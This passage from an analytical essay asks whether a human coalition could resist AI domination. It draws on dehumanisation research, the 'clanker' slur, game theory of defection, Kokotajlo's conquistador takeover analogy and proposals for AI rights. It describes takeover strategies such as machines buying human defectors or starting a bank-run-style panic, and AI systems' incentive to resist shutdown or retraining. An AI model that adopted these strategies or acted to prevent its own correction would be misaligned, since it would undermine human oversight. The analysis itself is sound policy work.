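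A human coalition could do serious harm whichever side is right about dehumanisation. Its members might attack an AI engineer because they saw him as a machine or as a traitor to humanity. Only a member of humanity can betray it, so if Manne is right, people might hate the engineer more than anything he built.

### Belief in human superiority

The Canadian psychologists Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson trace some prejudice between humans to the way people think about animals. According to their *interspecies model of prejudice*, people who see animals as far inferior to humans more easily liken human outsiders to animals, and this dehumanisation makes them more prejudiced against those outsiders. If nobody looked down on animals, comparing immigrants to them would do less damage.

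In 2010 Costello and Hodson reported that people who thought animals and humans were more alike tended to dehumanise immigrants less and view them more favourably. In an experiment, reading about how animals resemble humans also improved attitudes to immigrants, but reading about how humans resemble animals did not. In a 2014 study, white children who saw a sharper divide between humans and animals were more prejudiced against Black children, and dehumanisation explained the link.

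These studies are about animals, so they don't show that looking down on machines has the same effect. But the reasoning partly carries over, because anyone who learns to despise machines has a new low category to put people in. In the studies by Jackson and colleagues, thinking about robots usually made people less prejudiced, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to despise the robots.

Stressing how much humans and AI have in common, to avoid the dangers of a wide gap, may carry its own risk. In the studies in Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill's *AI-Induced Dehumanization* (2025), people who saw AI display social and emotional abilities thought of it as more humanlike. But they also came to see actual people as less human, and were more willing to accept poor treatment of them. Kim and McGill explain this as assimilation, in which people's idea of a human moves toward their idea of a machine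 when AI seems similar to humans. The effect did not appear when the AI's abilities were too unlike human ones for people to group the two together.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the similar worry that widely accepting AI systems as persons could make human qualities seem easy to copy and so less special.

Costello and Hodson's experiment worked by raising people's opinion of animals, whereas Kim and McGill's participants lowered their opinion of humans. A campaign could try to avoid both dangers by describing machines as different but not contemptible. For example, it could point out that a chatbot's sympathy is unlike a nurse's because the nurse has been ill herself. This wouldn't give people a new category to despise, but the campaign would still have to avoid suggesting that a brusque nurse is less human.

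### "Clanker"

In 2025 many people expressed contempt for machines, and their most popular slur was "clanker". According to Michigan Public's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025), the word comes from *Star Wars*, where characters use it for robots because of the noise the robots make. It spread on TikTok and Instagram that summer. In one popular video, a man and a woman drive past a delivery robot stopped on some grass and shout the word at it. US senator Ruben Gallego used the word to promote a bill that would let customer service callers insist on a human.

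Many of the jokes copy racism. In a video with more than 7.7 million views, a young Black man plays a father in 2044 whose daughter has brought home a robot boyfriend. He asks about the robot's intentions while coughing "clanker" into his fist. The video can easily be read as a satire on racist fathers, though Salon (2025) quotes social media users who thought the craze gave white people a way to "almost say slurs with plausible deniability".

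In *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives*, Mütt (2026) examined 20 news articles and many Reddit arguments about AI-related pejoratives such as "clanker". Thirteen articles called the words slurs in the headline without qualification, then hedged or avoided the label in the text. On Reddit, defenders of "clanker" often argued that it couldn't be a slur because AI has no feelings. One said that calling it a slur demeaned people who face real ones, and that the word was a protest against corporations. Critics replied that the robot's feelings didn't matter because the speakers were enjoying a form of contempt borrowed from racism.

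The critics have a stronger case against some words than others. Gallego's complaint about customer service has nothing to do with race. But "wireback" and "tinskin" imitate slurs for Mexicans and Native Americans, and would hardly be funny otherwise. Another variant blends "clanker" with the N-word, and Reddit users treated it as a sign that anti-AI language was turning into racist speech. Some users asked for anti-AI slurs that weren't racist, apparently because they wanted words as forceful as existing slurs but without the racist history.

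Such a word may be hard to find, because people have long imagined robots in racial terms. An essay in Glass Bead traces early stories of robot revolt to fears of slave uprisings and colonial resistance. It also includes a picture of "Rastus Robot", a robot from 1931 that its makers presented as a "mechanical negro".

None of this shows that saying "clanker" makes people more racist. Mütt did not test that, and the Reddit threads overrepresent people who like arguing about words. A racist can use the joke as cover, but someone who is merely tired of automated phone lines may use the word without changing his opinion of other people.

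### From machines to the people who like them

The insults soon spread from machines to humans. People also use "clanker" against those who defend machines or question the hostility toward them, according to Student Life's *Clanker* (2025). Prospect's *Is it okay to say clanker?* (2025) lists "slopper", "second-hand thinker" and "groksucker" for people who rely too much on chatbots. Mütt reports that "cogsucker" originally referred to AI itself but now mostly refers to people in relationships with AI. Some Reddit users think the word is homophobic.

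People use most of these words to call others lazy or servile. Those are human failings, so the words fit Manne's account better than Smith's. They could still damage a coalition. A widow who talks to a chatbot every evening because nobody else calls is unlikely to join a movement whose members laugh at her, and their laughter gives her another reason to prefer the chatbot.

Other insults deny that the target is a person. Estrada notes in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk* (2020) that people use "bot" to attack one another's credibility online. The accusation is useful in an argument because nobody is obliged to answer a program. "NPC", a video game term for a computer-controlled character, has likewise become an insult for people who supposedly can't think for themselves. Both insults are examples of mechanistic dehumanisation, though the speaker may not mean them literally.

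People may also make the accusation sincerely. As AI writing becomes harder to distinguish from human writing, a student who writes stiffly in her second language may have to prove that a machine didn't write her essay, though she has done nothing to help the machines and her writing only resembles theirs.

### Estrada on human supremacy

Estrada sees a danger in "human supremacy", by which he means the view that public policy should systematically favour human interests over others. The term comes from animal rights and environmental activists, who modelled it on "white supremacy".

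Estrada mainly criticises the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people should treat robots as servants they own. She worried that people who identify with machines will spend time and resources on them that other people need. Bryson later apologised for using the word "slave", but Estrada thinks the word was only part of the problem. In his view, she treats slavery as though the mistake was enslaving the wrong things. He also objects that she expects her readers to identify with the owners.

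Estrada's most important argument for a human coalition is that whoever sorts humans from machines gains power over everyone. If a society allows abusive treatment of machines but exempts humans, somebody has to identify the humans so that nobody mistakes them for machines. Estrada gives the example of laws that require bots to identify themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that a blanket rule would also apply to bots that people use for protected speech. In Mexico, activists used Twitter bots to get round state censorship and draw attention to a report on human rights abuses. Estrada says that silencing such bots can amount to silencing people.

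He also mentions a company whose delivery robots in California had human operators in Colombia, who earned less than two dollars an hour. A passer-by who shouted at one of these robots might have been shouting at a person.

This is a good reason to be wary of identity checks, but a weaker objection to putting humans first. A hospital can treat its patients before it repairs its computers without asking anyone to prove they are human. Sorting people from machines is a serious problem mainly online, where the two can be hard to tell apart, and it would be much worse if failing a check carried a severe penalty.

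### Birhane and van Dijk on robots and slaves

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, also reject the idea of robot slaves, but for a different reason. They were writing shortly before Estrada, mainly against philosophers who compare rights for robots with the emancipation of slaves and women. They argue that slavery was wrong because it treated people as instruments, whereas a robot is an instrument, "the very model against which we judge whether humans are dehumanized". In their view, listing robots with slaves and women therefore lowers the status of the people without raising that of the robots. They want ethicists to focus on people AI already harms, for example through biased systems and exploited labour.

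Estrada tries to avoid this objection by saying that he isn't comparing the experiences of robots with those of oppressed people, only pointing out that powerful groups use the same tactic of classifying beings by type. But he admits that the phrase "human supremacy" draws on a deliberately provocative analogy, and his argument about classification works just as well without it. Birhane and van Dijk seem right that the analogy does more harm than good.

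They also show that people can put humans first for the sake of those whom others have treated as less than human. Estrada cites them to show how widely ethicists still endorse Bryson's priorities, and they readily accept the label "anthropocentric". But they use those priorities to criticise the companies that design and sell AI. The owners of machines would find it hard to hide behind a coalition that took this approach.

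### Whether a machine can be a victim of dehumanisation

Bryson asked whether dehumanisation is wrong only when it happens to someone who is human. Birhane and van Dijk reply that it is impossible to dehumanise something that was never human. They add that anyone who calls a robot a slave has already humanised it. The linguist Adam Aleksic similarly told NPR that people who call robots "clankers" raise them to the level of humans in order to dehumanise them.

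The charge of dehumanising AI makes little sense on Smith's account, since someone who says that a chatbot isn't human is right. On Haslam's account, denying that a chatbot has warmth would be unjust only if it had some. If AI systems turned out to have feelings, ignoring those feelings could be cruel, but "dehumanisation" would still be an odd word for it, just as it would be for kicking a dog.

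There is an exception if "human" has its everyday meaning instead of its biological one. Grau thought that neighbours who turned out to be made of silicon would still be human in the everyday sense. If others then began to treat them as appliances, that would be ordinary dehumanisation. Present AI systems don't have the place in human life that such neighbours would have, though some people who love a chatbot might disagree.

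Abusing a machine might still harm the abuser. Birhane and van Dijk compare it to Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a man who was really an actor. The actor suffered no injustice, but some participants were traumatised because they thought they might have killed him. Birhane and van Dijk argue that people who treat robots as slaves likewise turn themselves into slave owners, even though the robots are not victims.

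AI companies have begun to make rules about such behaviour. *Anthropic Moves Us One Step Closer to Making 'Clanker' a Slur* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Elon Musk, who had defended favouring humans in his argument with Page, wrote that "cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok". *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026) contrasts this statement with the harm Musk's cuts to the US government did to people.

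Novak's complaint is about Musk's priorities, and it doesn't show that cruelty to AI is harmless. A human coalition would give up little by accepting a rule like Anthropic's, because people can refuse to be ruled by a machine without tormenting it.

### What an appeal to humanity would need

A coalition could avoid much of this harm by making membership unconditional. People who sent help to Williams's burning building wouldn't ask whether the occupants used ChatGPT. A human coalition that worked the same way would protect everyone, including the widow and the engineer, without testing anyone's warmth or loyalty.

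The coalition's members could also unite around what they oppose. Serene Khader, a philosopher whom Estrada follows, thinks feminists can do this. Members wouldn't have to agree that a good human life is warm, sociable or free of gadgets, so there would be no ideal for anyone to fall short of.

Some people would still do harm on the machines' behalf. An engineer who helped an AI system seize power could be tried for it, and trying him would treat him as a responsible human being, which calling him a clanker doesn't. The widow has harmed nobody, so there would be no grounds to try her.

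A campaign that kept to these limits and renounced contempt might attract fewer people, because contempt is exciting, and that would weaken premise 3. The rescuers apparently acted without contempt, but there were few of them. Leaders also can't control what their supporters say, and the term "clanker" spread without any leaders.

Premise 4 can therefore hold, but only for some appeals to humanity and with some luck. Name-calling alone probably wouldn't be bad enough to rule out resisting machine domination, but persecuting the machines' supposed friends might be. If Luft is right, the danger would grow once the conflict became violent, because people who had attacked engineers would want to believe the engineers deserved it.

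## Why members of a human coalition might defect

A human coalition could treat everyone decently and still fall apart because some members would do better by defecting. People who want the coalition to succeed may still let others do the work, and the machines may offer some of them a reward for changing sides. Both possibilities cast doubt on Premise 5, that a coalition built on shared humanity would hold against quarrels and offers.

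### Leaving the work to others

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. Suppose a law to restrain AI would be worth 1,000 dollars to each of ten million people, and a campaign could win it if each of them gave 10 dollars. One person's 10 dollars would hardly affect the result, and the law would protect her whether or not she gave. Each person is therefore better off keeping the money, but when they all keep it, the campaign fails and each loses 1,000 dollars to save 10.

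A free rider is someone who enjoys a benefit without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of someone who goes on polluting while others keep the air clean, and describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but they would all be better off if everyone cooperated than if no one did.

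Safety from machine domination would be like clean air, because nobody could restrict it to the countries that had helped secure it. If every country but one stopped building dangerous AI, the remaining country would share in the safety and have the market to itself. But that country might also destroy the safety for everyone, whereas a single polluter does little harm to the air.

Olson thought that large groups overcome free riding mainly by compulsion, as when governments collect taxes, or by giving members something outsiders can't have, such as a union's cheap insurance. He expected small groups to do better, because each member gains more from contributing and the others notice if he stops. A few governments and companies control most of the chips and data centres that advanced AI needs, so they might manage an agreement that eight billion people couldn't, although they also profit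 most from AI.

People do vote, strike and give blood, so Olson's reasoning can't fully explain how people behave. Someone who feels solidarity with others may contribute because she wants to do her part, even though she knows her part is tiny. But she might still stop if she thought everyone else was free riding.

### Ten groups and a machine bloc

Unlike a free rider, who only fails to contribute, a defector helps the other side. Game theorists study defection by asking whether a game has a *core*. A division of the gains is in the core if no subgroup could break away and make all its own members better off. If no such division exists, the core is empty, and some players could do better by abandoning whatever agreement they reach.

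In a simple example, ten human groups with a power of 1 each face a bloc of machines with a power of 4. The stronger side wins and shares out 10 units of whatever people value, such as wealth or land. If the humans stay united, they win by 10 to 4 and each group gets 1 unit.

The humans still win by 9 to 5 if one member defects and by 8 to 6 if two do. Three defectors produce a tie, and a fourth lets the machines win by 8 to 6. The machines then have 10 units to distribute, so they can offer the four defectors up to 2.5 each. If they offer 2.4, each defector more than doubles its share and the machines keep 0.4, which is more than they would get by losing.

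The humans can't prevent this by dividing their winnings differently. Under any division, the four groups with the least will have at most 4 units in total, and the machines can always offer them more.

The machines' deal isn't stable either. The six losing groups have nothing, and they need only two of the defectors back to win by 8 to 6. They could offer those two 3 units each and still have 4 units for themselves. The machines could then make a new offer, and the bidding could go on forever. Any eight human groups can win without the other two, so in a stable division every set of eight would have to hold all 10 units. That is impossible, so no division is stable, which game theorists call an empty core.

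This argument also implies a danger from within the human coalition. Eight human groups could exclude the other two and take 1.25 units each, much as Brit feared that great powers would make a deal over AI at the expense of smaller countries. This would be reckless, because if the excluded groups joined the machines, the machines would need only two more groups to win. The excluded groups would accept almost anything, so the machines could offer nearly 5 units to each of the two groups they still needed.

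If the core is empty, bargaining over shares can't settle the outcome, though the humans could still win. The outcome then depends largely on who can make an agreement hold at the decisive moment. If a machine victory were permanent, the machines' alliance would only have to last until they had won.

### Loyalty and distrust

Loyalty can hold the ten groups together if it is strong enough. If a group values standing by the others in addition to the 1 unit it would gain from victory, it will refuse 2.5 units when that loyalty is worth more than 1.5 units to it. The group would then have to value loyalty more than 1.5 times as much as everything else it stood to gain from victory. The partiality for humanity that Pugh and colleagues defend, which mostly breaks ties, would hardly be enough.

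Not every group has to be that loyal. The machines need four groups to win and have only 10 units to spend, so the outcome depends on the average loyalty of the four least loyal groups. If three of them cared nothing for humanity but the fourth cared a great deal, the machines could force a tie but couldn't win.

Distrust of the machines also discourages defection. If a group thinks there is a chance *p* that the machines will keep their promise, and expects nothing if they break it, the offer is worth 2.5*p*, which is less than the 1 unit from staying if *p* is below 40 per cent. A group might well doubt the promise, because the machines will no longer need its help once they have won. But it would more readily believe a large promise from an AI system that had kept ten thousand small ones.

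Loyalty and distrust can combine to prevent defection. If a group thinks the machines are 60 per cent likely to pay, the machines' offer is worth 1.5 units, and loyalty worth slightly more than 0.5 units is enough for the group to refuse it. So shared humanity might not have to influence people very much, as long as they also had good reason to distrust the machines.

These figures assume that each group expects the others to stay. If a group expects four others to sell out, staying will get it nothing, so even a one-in-ten chance of a share is better. This could resemble a bank run, in which customers who trust the bank still withdraw their money because they fear that others will. The machines might start such a run just by spreading a rumour that several groups had already signed.

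Unequal shares make defection easier to induce. If the four poorest groups could expect only 0.25 units each from a human victory, the machines could win them over with slightly more than 1 unit in total and keep almost 9. Those groups would also have less reason to be cautious. If the machines offered them 2.5 units each, they would be better off accepting as long as they thought the machines were more than 10 per cent likely to deliver.

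### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

In the Spanish conquest of Mexico, a small force won by recruiting allies from a much larger population. Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he took Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that the army in the final assault had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors. Many of these warriors came from Tlaxcala, a state that had long resisted the Aztecs.

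Kokotajlo infers that an AI could take over the world with only somewhat better technology and diplomacy than its opponents. He imagines humans fighting other humans who have AI advisers, rather than humans fighting robots. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down those who don't. He notes that the Spanish later broke their treaties and subjugated their allies too.

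Kokotajlo admits in the essay that he is not a historian, but he later read several histories and says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hasn't changed. Some readers thought he had underrated smallpox. He replied that it reached the capital only after Cortés had fled it, and that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. This is a reasonable answer about who won the siege, but later epidemics surely made it harder for the allies to resist Spanish rule.

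Historians also give the allies a central part. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall includes among the myths the idea that a handful of Spaniards achieved the conquest alone. Ross Hassig treats the war largely as one between Mesoamerican states, some of which used the Spaniards for their own purposes. Those purposes are hard to know exactly. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, points out that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war, and the Tlaxcalans had reason to exaggerate their loyalty when they later asked the Spanish crown for favours.

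They received some of those favours. Charles Gibson's *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century* (1952) describes how Tlaxcala kept its native government and escaped the private Spanish lords to whom other towns owed tribute and labour. The Spaniards gradually eroded these privileges, so they kept their promise only in part. In the ten-group example, defectors would still be better off than if they had stayed, even if the machines delivered only half of the promised 2.5 units.

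The analogy has an important flaw because the Tlaxcalans had no coalition to betray. They and the Aztecs were old enemies, and only the Spaniards classed them together as "Indians". The conquest therefore shows what can happen when people feel no loyalty based on what they have in common, rather than how people would behave if they already thought of one another as fellow humans. But if Americans and Chinese came to see each other as the Tlaxcalans saw the Aztecs, the thought of their common humanity might have little influence on them.

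The Tlaxcalans also had little to gain by staying out of the alliance with the Spanish, since they could expect more war with the Aztecs rather than an equal share of a common victory. They were like the poorest groups in the example, whom the machines could win over with a small offer. A human coalition that wanted to avoid the Aztecs' fate would have to give its weaker members something worth defending.

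People also have more reason to refuse an offer from machines than native groups had to refuse one from the Spaniards. After the conquest, the Spaniards still needed native farmers to feed them and native soldiers for their next campaigns, so they had a motive to keep some of their promises. AI systems that could run farms, factories and armies by themselves would have no such motive.

Allies who regret their choice may turn back too late. In Peru, the Spaniards ruled for a time through Manco Inca, a puppet emperor. He escaped and raised a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake his capital.

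### Owners and rival states

The ten groups in the example have equal power and the same goal. Real groups differ in both, and the owners of AI differ most from everyone else. They have some reason to be loyal to a coalition against machine domination, because a machine that ruled humans would rule them too. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that a company has a strong incentive to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own. A system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80 per cent.

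The owners of AI systems have different interests from other people even before anything goes wrong. A company that builds a more powerful system keeps most of the profit but shares the danger with eight billion people. Its managers might accept a 1 per cent chance of losing control of the system to stay ahead of a rival, even though most of the people at risk would refuse if asked.

Owners may also disagree with the coalition about the legal status of machines, though it isn't obvious which status they would prefer. The social scientist Lucius Caviola, in *AI rights will divide us*, expects companies to oppose rights for AI, because they could gain trillions of dollars by owning AI workers and would lose that money if the workers owned themselves. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, expects companies to find some uses for AI personhood. A company could set up an AI as a separate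 legal entity, let it take risks that the company wouldn't take in its own name, and let it go bankrupt if they turned out badly. Both could be right, since a company might want its AI to be legally liable for harm but otherwise remain company property.

States are divided too. In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times, though he acknowledged that letting AIs act on their own judgement carries real risks. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) report in *The Rights Monster* that Delaware is exploring a kind of company run entirely by an AI agent, while at least four other US states explicitly prohibit AI personhood. An AI-run company would need only one place to register, just as a shipowner who dislikes his own country's rules needs only one other country's flag. The country that registered the company would collect the fees, while the risks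 would be spread across the world.

A government may also fear its rivals more than it fears machines. It would then have reason to hand more of its defence to AI systems to keep up with them, even if it would prefer that nobody did. Kokotajlo's humans with AI advisers could arise this way, without anyone deciding to betray humanity.

### Attachment to AI companions

Some people would find it hard to side against AI because they are fond of a particular system. When OpenAI replaced its model 4o in early 2026, some users campaigned to save it and called the replacement cruel. Brakel also mentions a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that more than a hundred people attended. Caviola expects such attachments to become common as AI companions get better at listening and remembering what users tell them. Some companions may ask for more freedom, and people who love them will want to help.

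People can have these feelings without believing that the AI has any. PRISM's *Lucius Caviola* describes experiments in which people playing economic games refused to "harm" an AI even though they said it wasn't conscious. People who hesitate to harm an AI they have just met and believe isn't conscious might hesitate much more to harm one that has kept them company for years.

However, attachment to AI companions may be too narrow to make people support machine rule. Caviola compares these companions to pets. Many people love their dogs but give little thought to pigs on factory farms, and he expects them to care about the AI they talk to while ignoring the systems that work in the background. A man who would fight to keep his companion might gladly let the government switch off an AI that was taking over the power grid. The coalition would lose him mainly if it insisted on treating both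 AIs the same way.

### Disagreement over sentience

People may also disagree about whether AI systems can feel anything. Futurism reports that the philosopher Jonathan Birch told The Guardian he fears "huge social ruptures" over this. People who think AI can feel would see the other side as cruelly exploiting it, and the other side would see them as deluded. Each side would have a moral reason to distrust the other, and such a dispute is harder to settle than one over money.

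Caviola thinks the question of whether AI can be conscious could become as divisive as abortion. In Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide*, he reports a survey of 1,202 Americans, of whom 45 per cent thought AI could never be conscious and 23 per cent thought it could. The rest weren't sure. Experts are unlikely to settle the question, because they disagree too, and because an AI trained on human writing can talk convincingly about feelings whether or not it has any. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that no test could settle it by itself, since people would still have to interpret the result. Even if everyone agreed that an AI could suffer, they might disagree about what to do. Caviola points out that most people believe pigs feel pain and still disagree about how to treat them.

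For now, though, most people seem to be on the same side. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 77 per cent of registered US voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11 per cent said that advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports experiments in which 3,455 participants remained, on average, deeply sceptical even when they imagined AI systems indistinguishable from humans.

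These results suggest that an even split is unlikely in the near future, but they don't rule out a serious one. Among voters under 30, 21 per cent favoured eventual rights, and younger people may spend more of their lives with AI companions. An earlier survey that Caviola cites found 38 per cent in favour of some legal rights for AI, so the answer seems to depend heavily on what is asked. Even a small minority can do a lot of damage if it includes the people who run the data centres.

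According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), lawmakers in 12 US states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal status or declare that it isn't conscious. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* lists religious belief, child safety and the wish to keep humans accountable among the motives. People can share the last two without having any opinion about machine consciousness, so a law that declares machines unconscious may drive away people who would have supported a ban on machine rule.

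In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) hope that people can agree on policies while continuing to disagree about consciousness. Opposition to machine domination seems a good candidate for such agreement. Someone who believes that AI systems suffer can want to protect them without wanting them to rule, just as someone can campaign for the welfare of pigs without wanting pigs to govern. The agreement would be harder to keep if controlling AI systems required treating them in ways that some members of the coalition considered cruel.

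Another way to avoid the dispute would be to build AI systems that hardly anyone could believe were conscious. Hoel and Aguirre recommend designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. But Caviola suspects that some customers will want companions with real feelings, and that companies will try to provide them unless the law forbids it.

### Fewer members, divided machines

A human coalition can win without every human. In the ten-group example, eight groups win even if the other two join the machines. If the others stay neutral, five are enough, since they win by 5 to 4. A group that changes sides reduces the humans' lead by two, while one that stays neutral reduces it by only one, so the coalition should be much more worried about defectors than about people who won't help. People who decline on principle to side with humanity could stay neutral without changing the result,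 as long as there weren't too many of them.

This reply is less reassuring if power is unequal. If one group had a power of 4 and six others had 1 each, the strong group could reverse the result by itself. A country that made most of the world's advanced chips might be in that position. Even a coalition supported by nearly everyone on Earth could then depend on a few people in one government.

AI systems may not form a single bloc either, as Hanson argued. Suppose the machines in the example are four separate systems with a power of 1 each. One system acting alone would need seven human groups to win by 8 to 6. It could offer each group at most about 1.43 units, so a group would refuse if it valued loyalty at more than about 0.43 units, or if it thought the system was less than 70 per cent likely to keep its promise. Even if the system won, seven of the eight winners would be human, so the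 result would hardly be a machine takeover.

Kokotajlo doubts that divisions among AI systems would protect anyone. Cortés defeated a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war while conquering Peru, but both conquests still succeeded. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be good at coordinating and thinks they could take over while competing fiercely with each other. But the conquistadors shared a language, a religion and a king, and it is unclear what rival AI systems would share.

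### Trading with the machines

Salib and Goldstein propose to make conflict less attractive, which would reduce the need for a human coalition. They start from current law, which treats AI systems as property. If a capable AI has goals its owner dislikes, the owner will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has reason to prevent that. This puts humans and machines in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has an incentive to disable the other first even though a fight would be terrible for both.

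As a made-up example, suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other keeps the peace (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0).

Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help much, because an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down has little left to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more powerful, and because humans would lose whatever the AI gained from it.

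They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, the other wouldn't be around to sue. But they could make billions of small bargains. People might give an AI computing time to pursue its own goals, for example, in return for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain would leave both sides better off, and a war would end all future bargains.

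If trade adds 4 to what each side gets from peace in the made-up example, peace is worth 7, which is more than the 5 a side gets by attacking a peaceful partner. Trade also changes the problem of the empty core. The ten groups and the machines were fighting over a fixed prize, so one side could gain only what another lost. Mathematicians have proved that, under standard assumptions, games in which the players only exchange goods have a nonempty core. But trade doesn't remove the need for trust, because even with the added 4, a side in the made-up example would still do better to attack a partner who was about to attack.

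Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans will have it for longer than most people expect, even if AI becomes better at every task. Suppose an AI could earn 1,000 dollars an hour designing drugs or 50 dollars an hour inspecting roofs. It would lose 950 dollars for every hour it spent on a roof, so it would do better to hire a human inspector. Running another copy of the AI wouldn't change this as long as computing power was scarce, because that copy could be designing drugs too.

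This reasoning shows that humans will be able to find work at some wage, but not that they could live on it. Horses could still pull carts after the lorry was invented, but their work usually no longer paid for their feed. If the land that fed a roof inspector could earn more as a data centre site, an AI might prefer the land to his services. Peaceful trade lasts only while it is worth more to the machines than what they could take by force, minus their losses in fighting for it.

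Hoel and Aguirre reject the proposal's basic idea. They argue that almost any rights for AI would lead gradually to a "rights monster" that leaves humans without power, and they want natural persons to keep control of every AI system. The ten-group example supports part of their worry. If trade enriched the machines and raised their power from 4 to 6, they would need only three defectors to win by 9 to 7. The machines could offer each defector up to 3.33 units, and a group would refuse only if it valued its loyalty at more than 2.33 units. Every company that did business with the machines would also have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

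Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it for fraud, violence or building up too much power. They don't claim this would remove the danger. Brakel doubts that a fine would affect an AI as it affects a person. Even if it did, someone would have to be able to collect the fine, and humans would have to set limits on machine power while they could still enforce them.

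## What has held real coalitions of humans together

In the ten-group example, whether the humans held together depended on how much they valued loyalty, which we can't work out by arithmetic. We can't measure it directly either, because humanity as a whole has never formed a coalition. But people have appealed to shared humanity against a virus, climate change and, most recently, the companies that build AI. Some of them had quarrels to overcome or offers to refuse, so their record is evidence about premise 5. It also helps show whether a shared identity or a shared cause kept people together when they did cooperate.

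### Solidarity based on a cause

Tommie Shelby argues in *We Who Are Dark* (2005) that a movement can be stronger if it requires its members to have less in common. He distinguishes a thin Black identity, which depends only on appearance and ancestry, from a thick one, which adds a culture or a set of values. He thinks a movement built on the thick identity would divide people, because Black Americans disagree about what being Black involves, and some would soon accuse others of not being Black enough. He would rather they united around their common vulnerability to racism and left questions of culture and values open.

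Humans could make the same choice. Species membership is a thin identity, and an ideal of human life as warm, devout or close to nature would be a thick one. A coalition built on that ideal would spend much of its time arguing about who lived up to it.

Sally Scholz argues that political solidarity comes from each person's commitment to the cause, so members don't even need a common vulnerability. That commitment brings duties, such as cooperating with other members and taking their criticism seriously. People who benefit from an injustice can join the struggle against it, but they have to be ready to give up some of what they gain. An AI engineer could therefore belong to a coalition against machine domination, but might have to leave their job first.

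Andrea Sangiovanni sets a stricter test for solidarity in *Solidarity as Joint Action* (2015). Besides sharing a goal and one another's fates, people must each intend to do their part, pursue the goal without overriding the others' wishes, and be ready to make significant sacrifices. People can do all this because they have the same job, religion or cause, so the test favours neither shared identity nor a shared cause as the basis for solidarity.

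In August 1980, workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk, Poland, nearly abandoned the smaller workplaces that had gone on strike to support them. The managers offered the shipyard workers a pay rise and agreed to reinstate Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator they had fired, and Lech Wałęsa declared the strike over. The smaller workplaces had won nothing. Henryka Krzywonos, a tram driver, told the shipyard workers that the others would be lost without them, and Walentynowicz and a nurse, Alina Pienkowska, persuaded people not to leave. Many had already gone home, but enough stayed to keep the strike going. Two weeks later the government agreed to allow independent trade unions.

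Premise 5 is about this kind of offer, because the managers tried to satisfy the strongest group and leave out the rest. The workers refused mainly for the sake of a common cause. But they also shared a city, a nation and, for the most part, a church, and the people asking them to stay did so in person. Members of a worldwide coalition would seldom have any of these advantages.

### The pandemic

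During the COVID-19 pandemic, Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and colleagues (2021) questioned more than 2,500 people in about 80 countries. The more strongly participants identified with all humanity, the more willing they said they were to follow health advice, give masks they had at home to a hospital or help a sick stranger. Identifying with humanity predicted their answers better than identifying with a country or local community did.

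The situations were imaginary, and kindness may explain both helping strangers and feeling close to humanity. Feeling close to a nation also went with good behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Jay Van Bavel and colleagues (2022) surveyed almost 50,000 people in 67 countries. Those who identified more strongly with their nation reported keeping their distance from others more and supported public health measures more. An Italian who stayed at home to protect other Italians also protected any foreigners he would have met, so during a lockdown it hardly mattered which group he had in mind.

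Once there were Covid-19 vaccines to share out, a country's wealth mattered a great deal. By mid-November 2020, according to Anthony So and Joshua Woo in the *BMJ*, high-income countries had reserved 51 per cent of the doses that governments had ordered in advance, though they had only 14 per cent of the world's people. The following January, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, said that richer countries had given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest had given only 25 doses. COVAX, the international programme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it didn't reach its first billion until January 2022.

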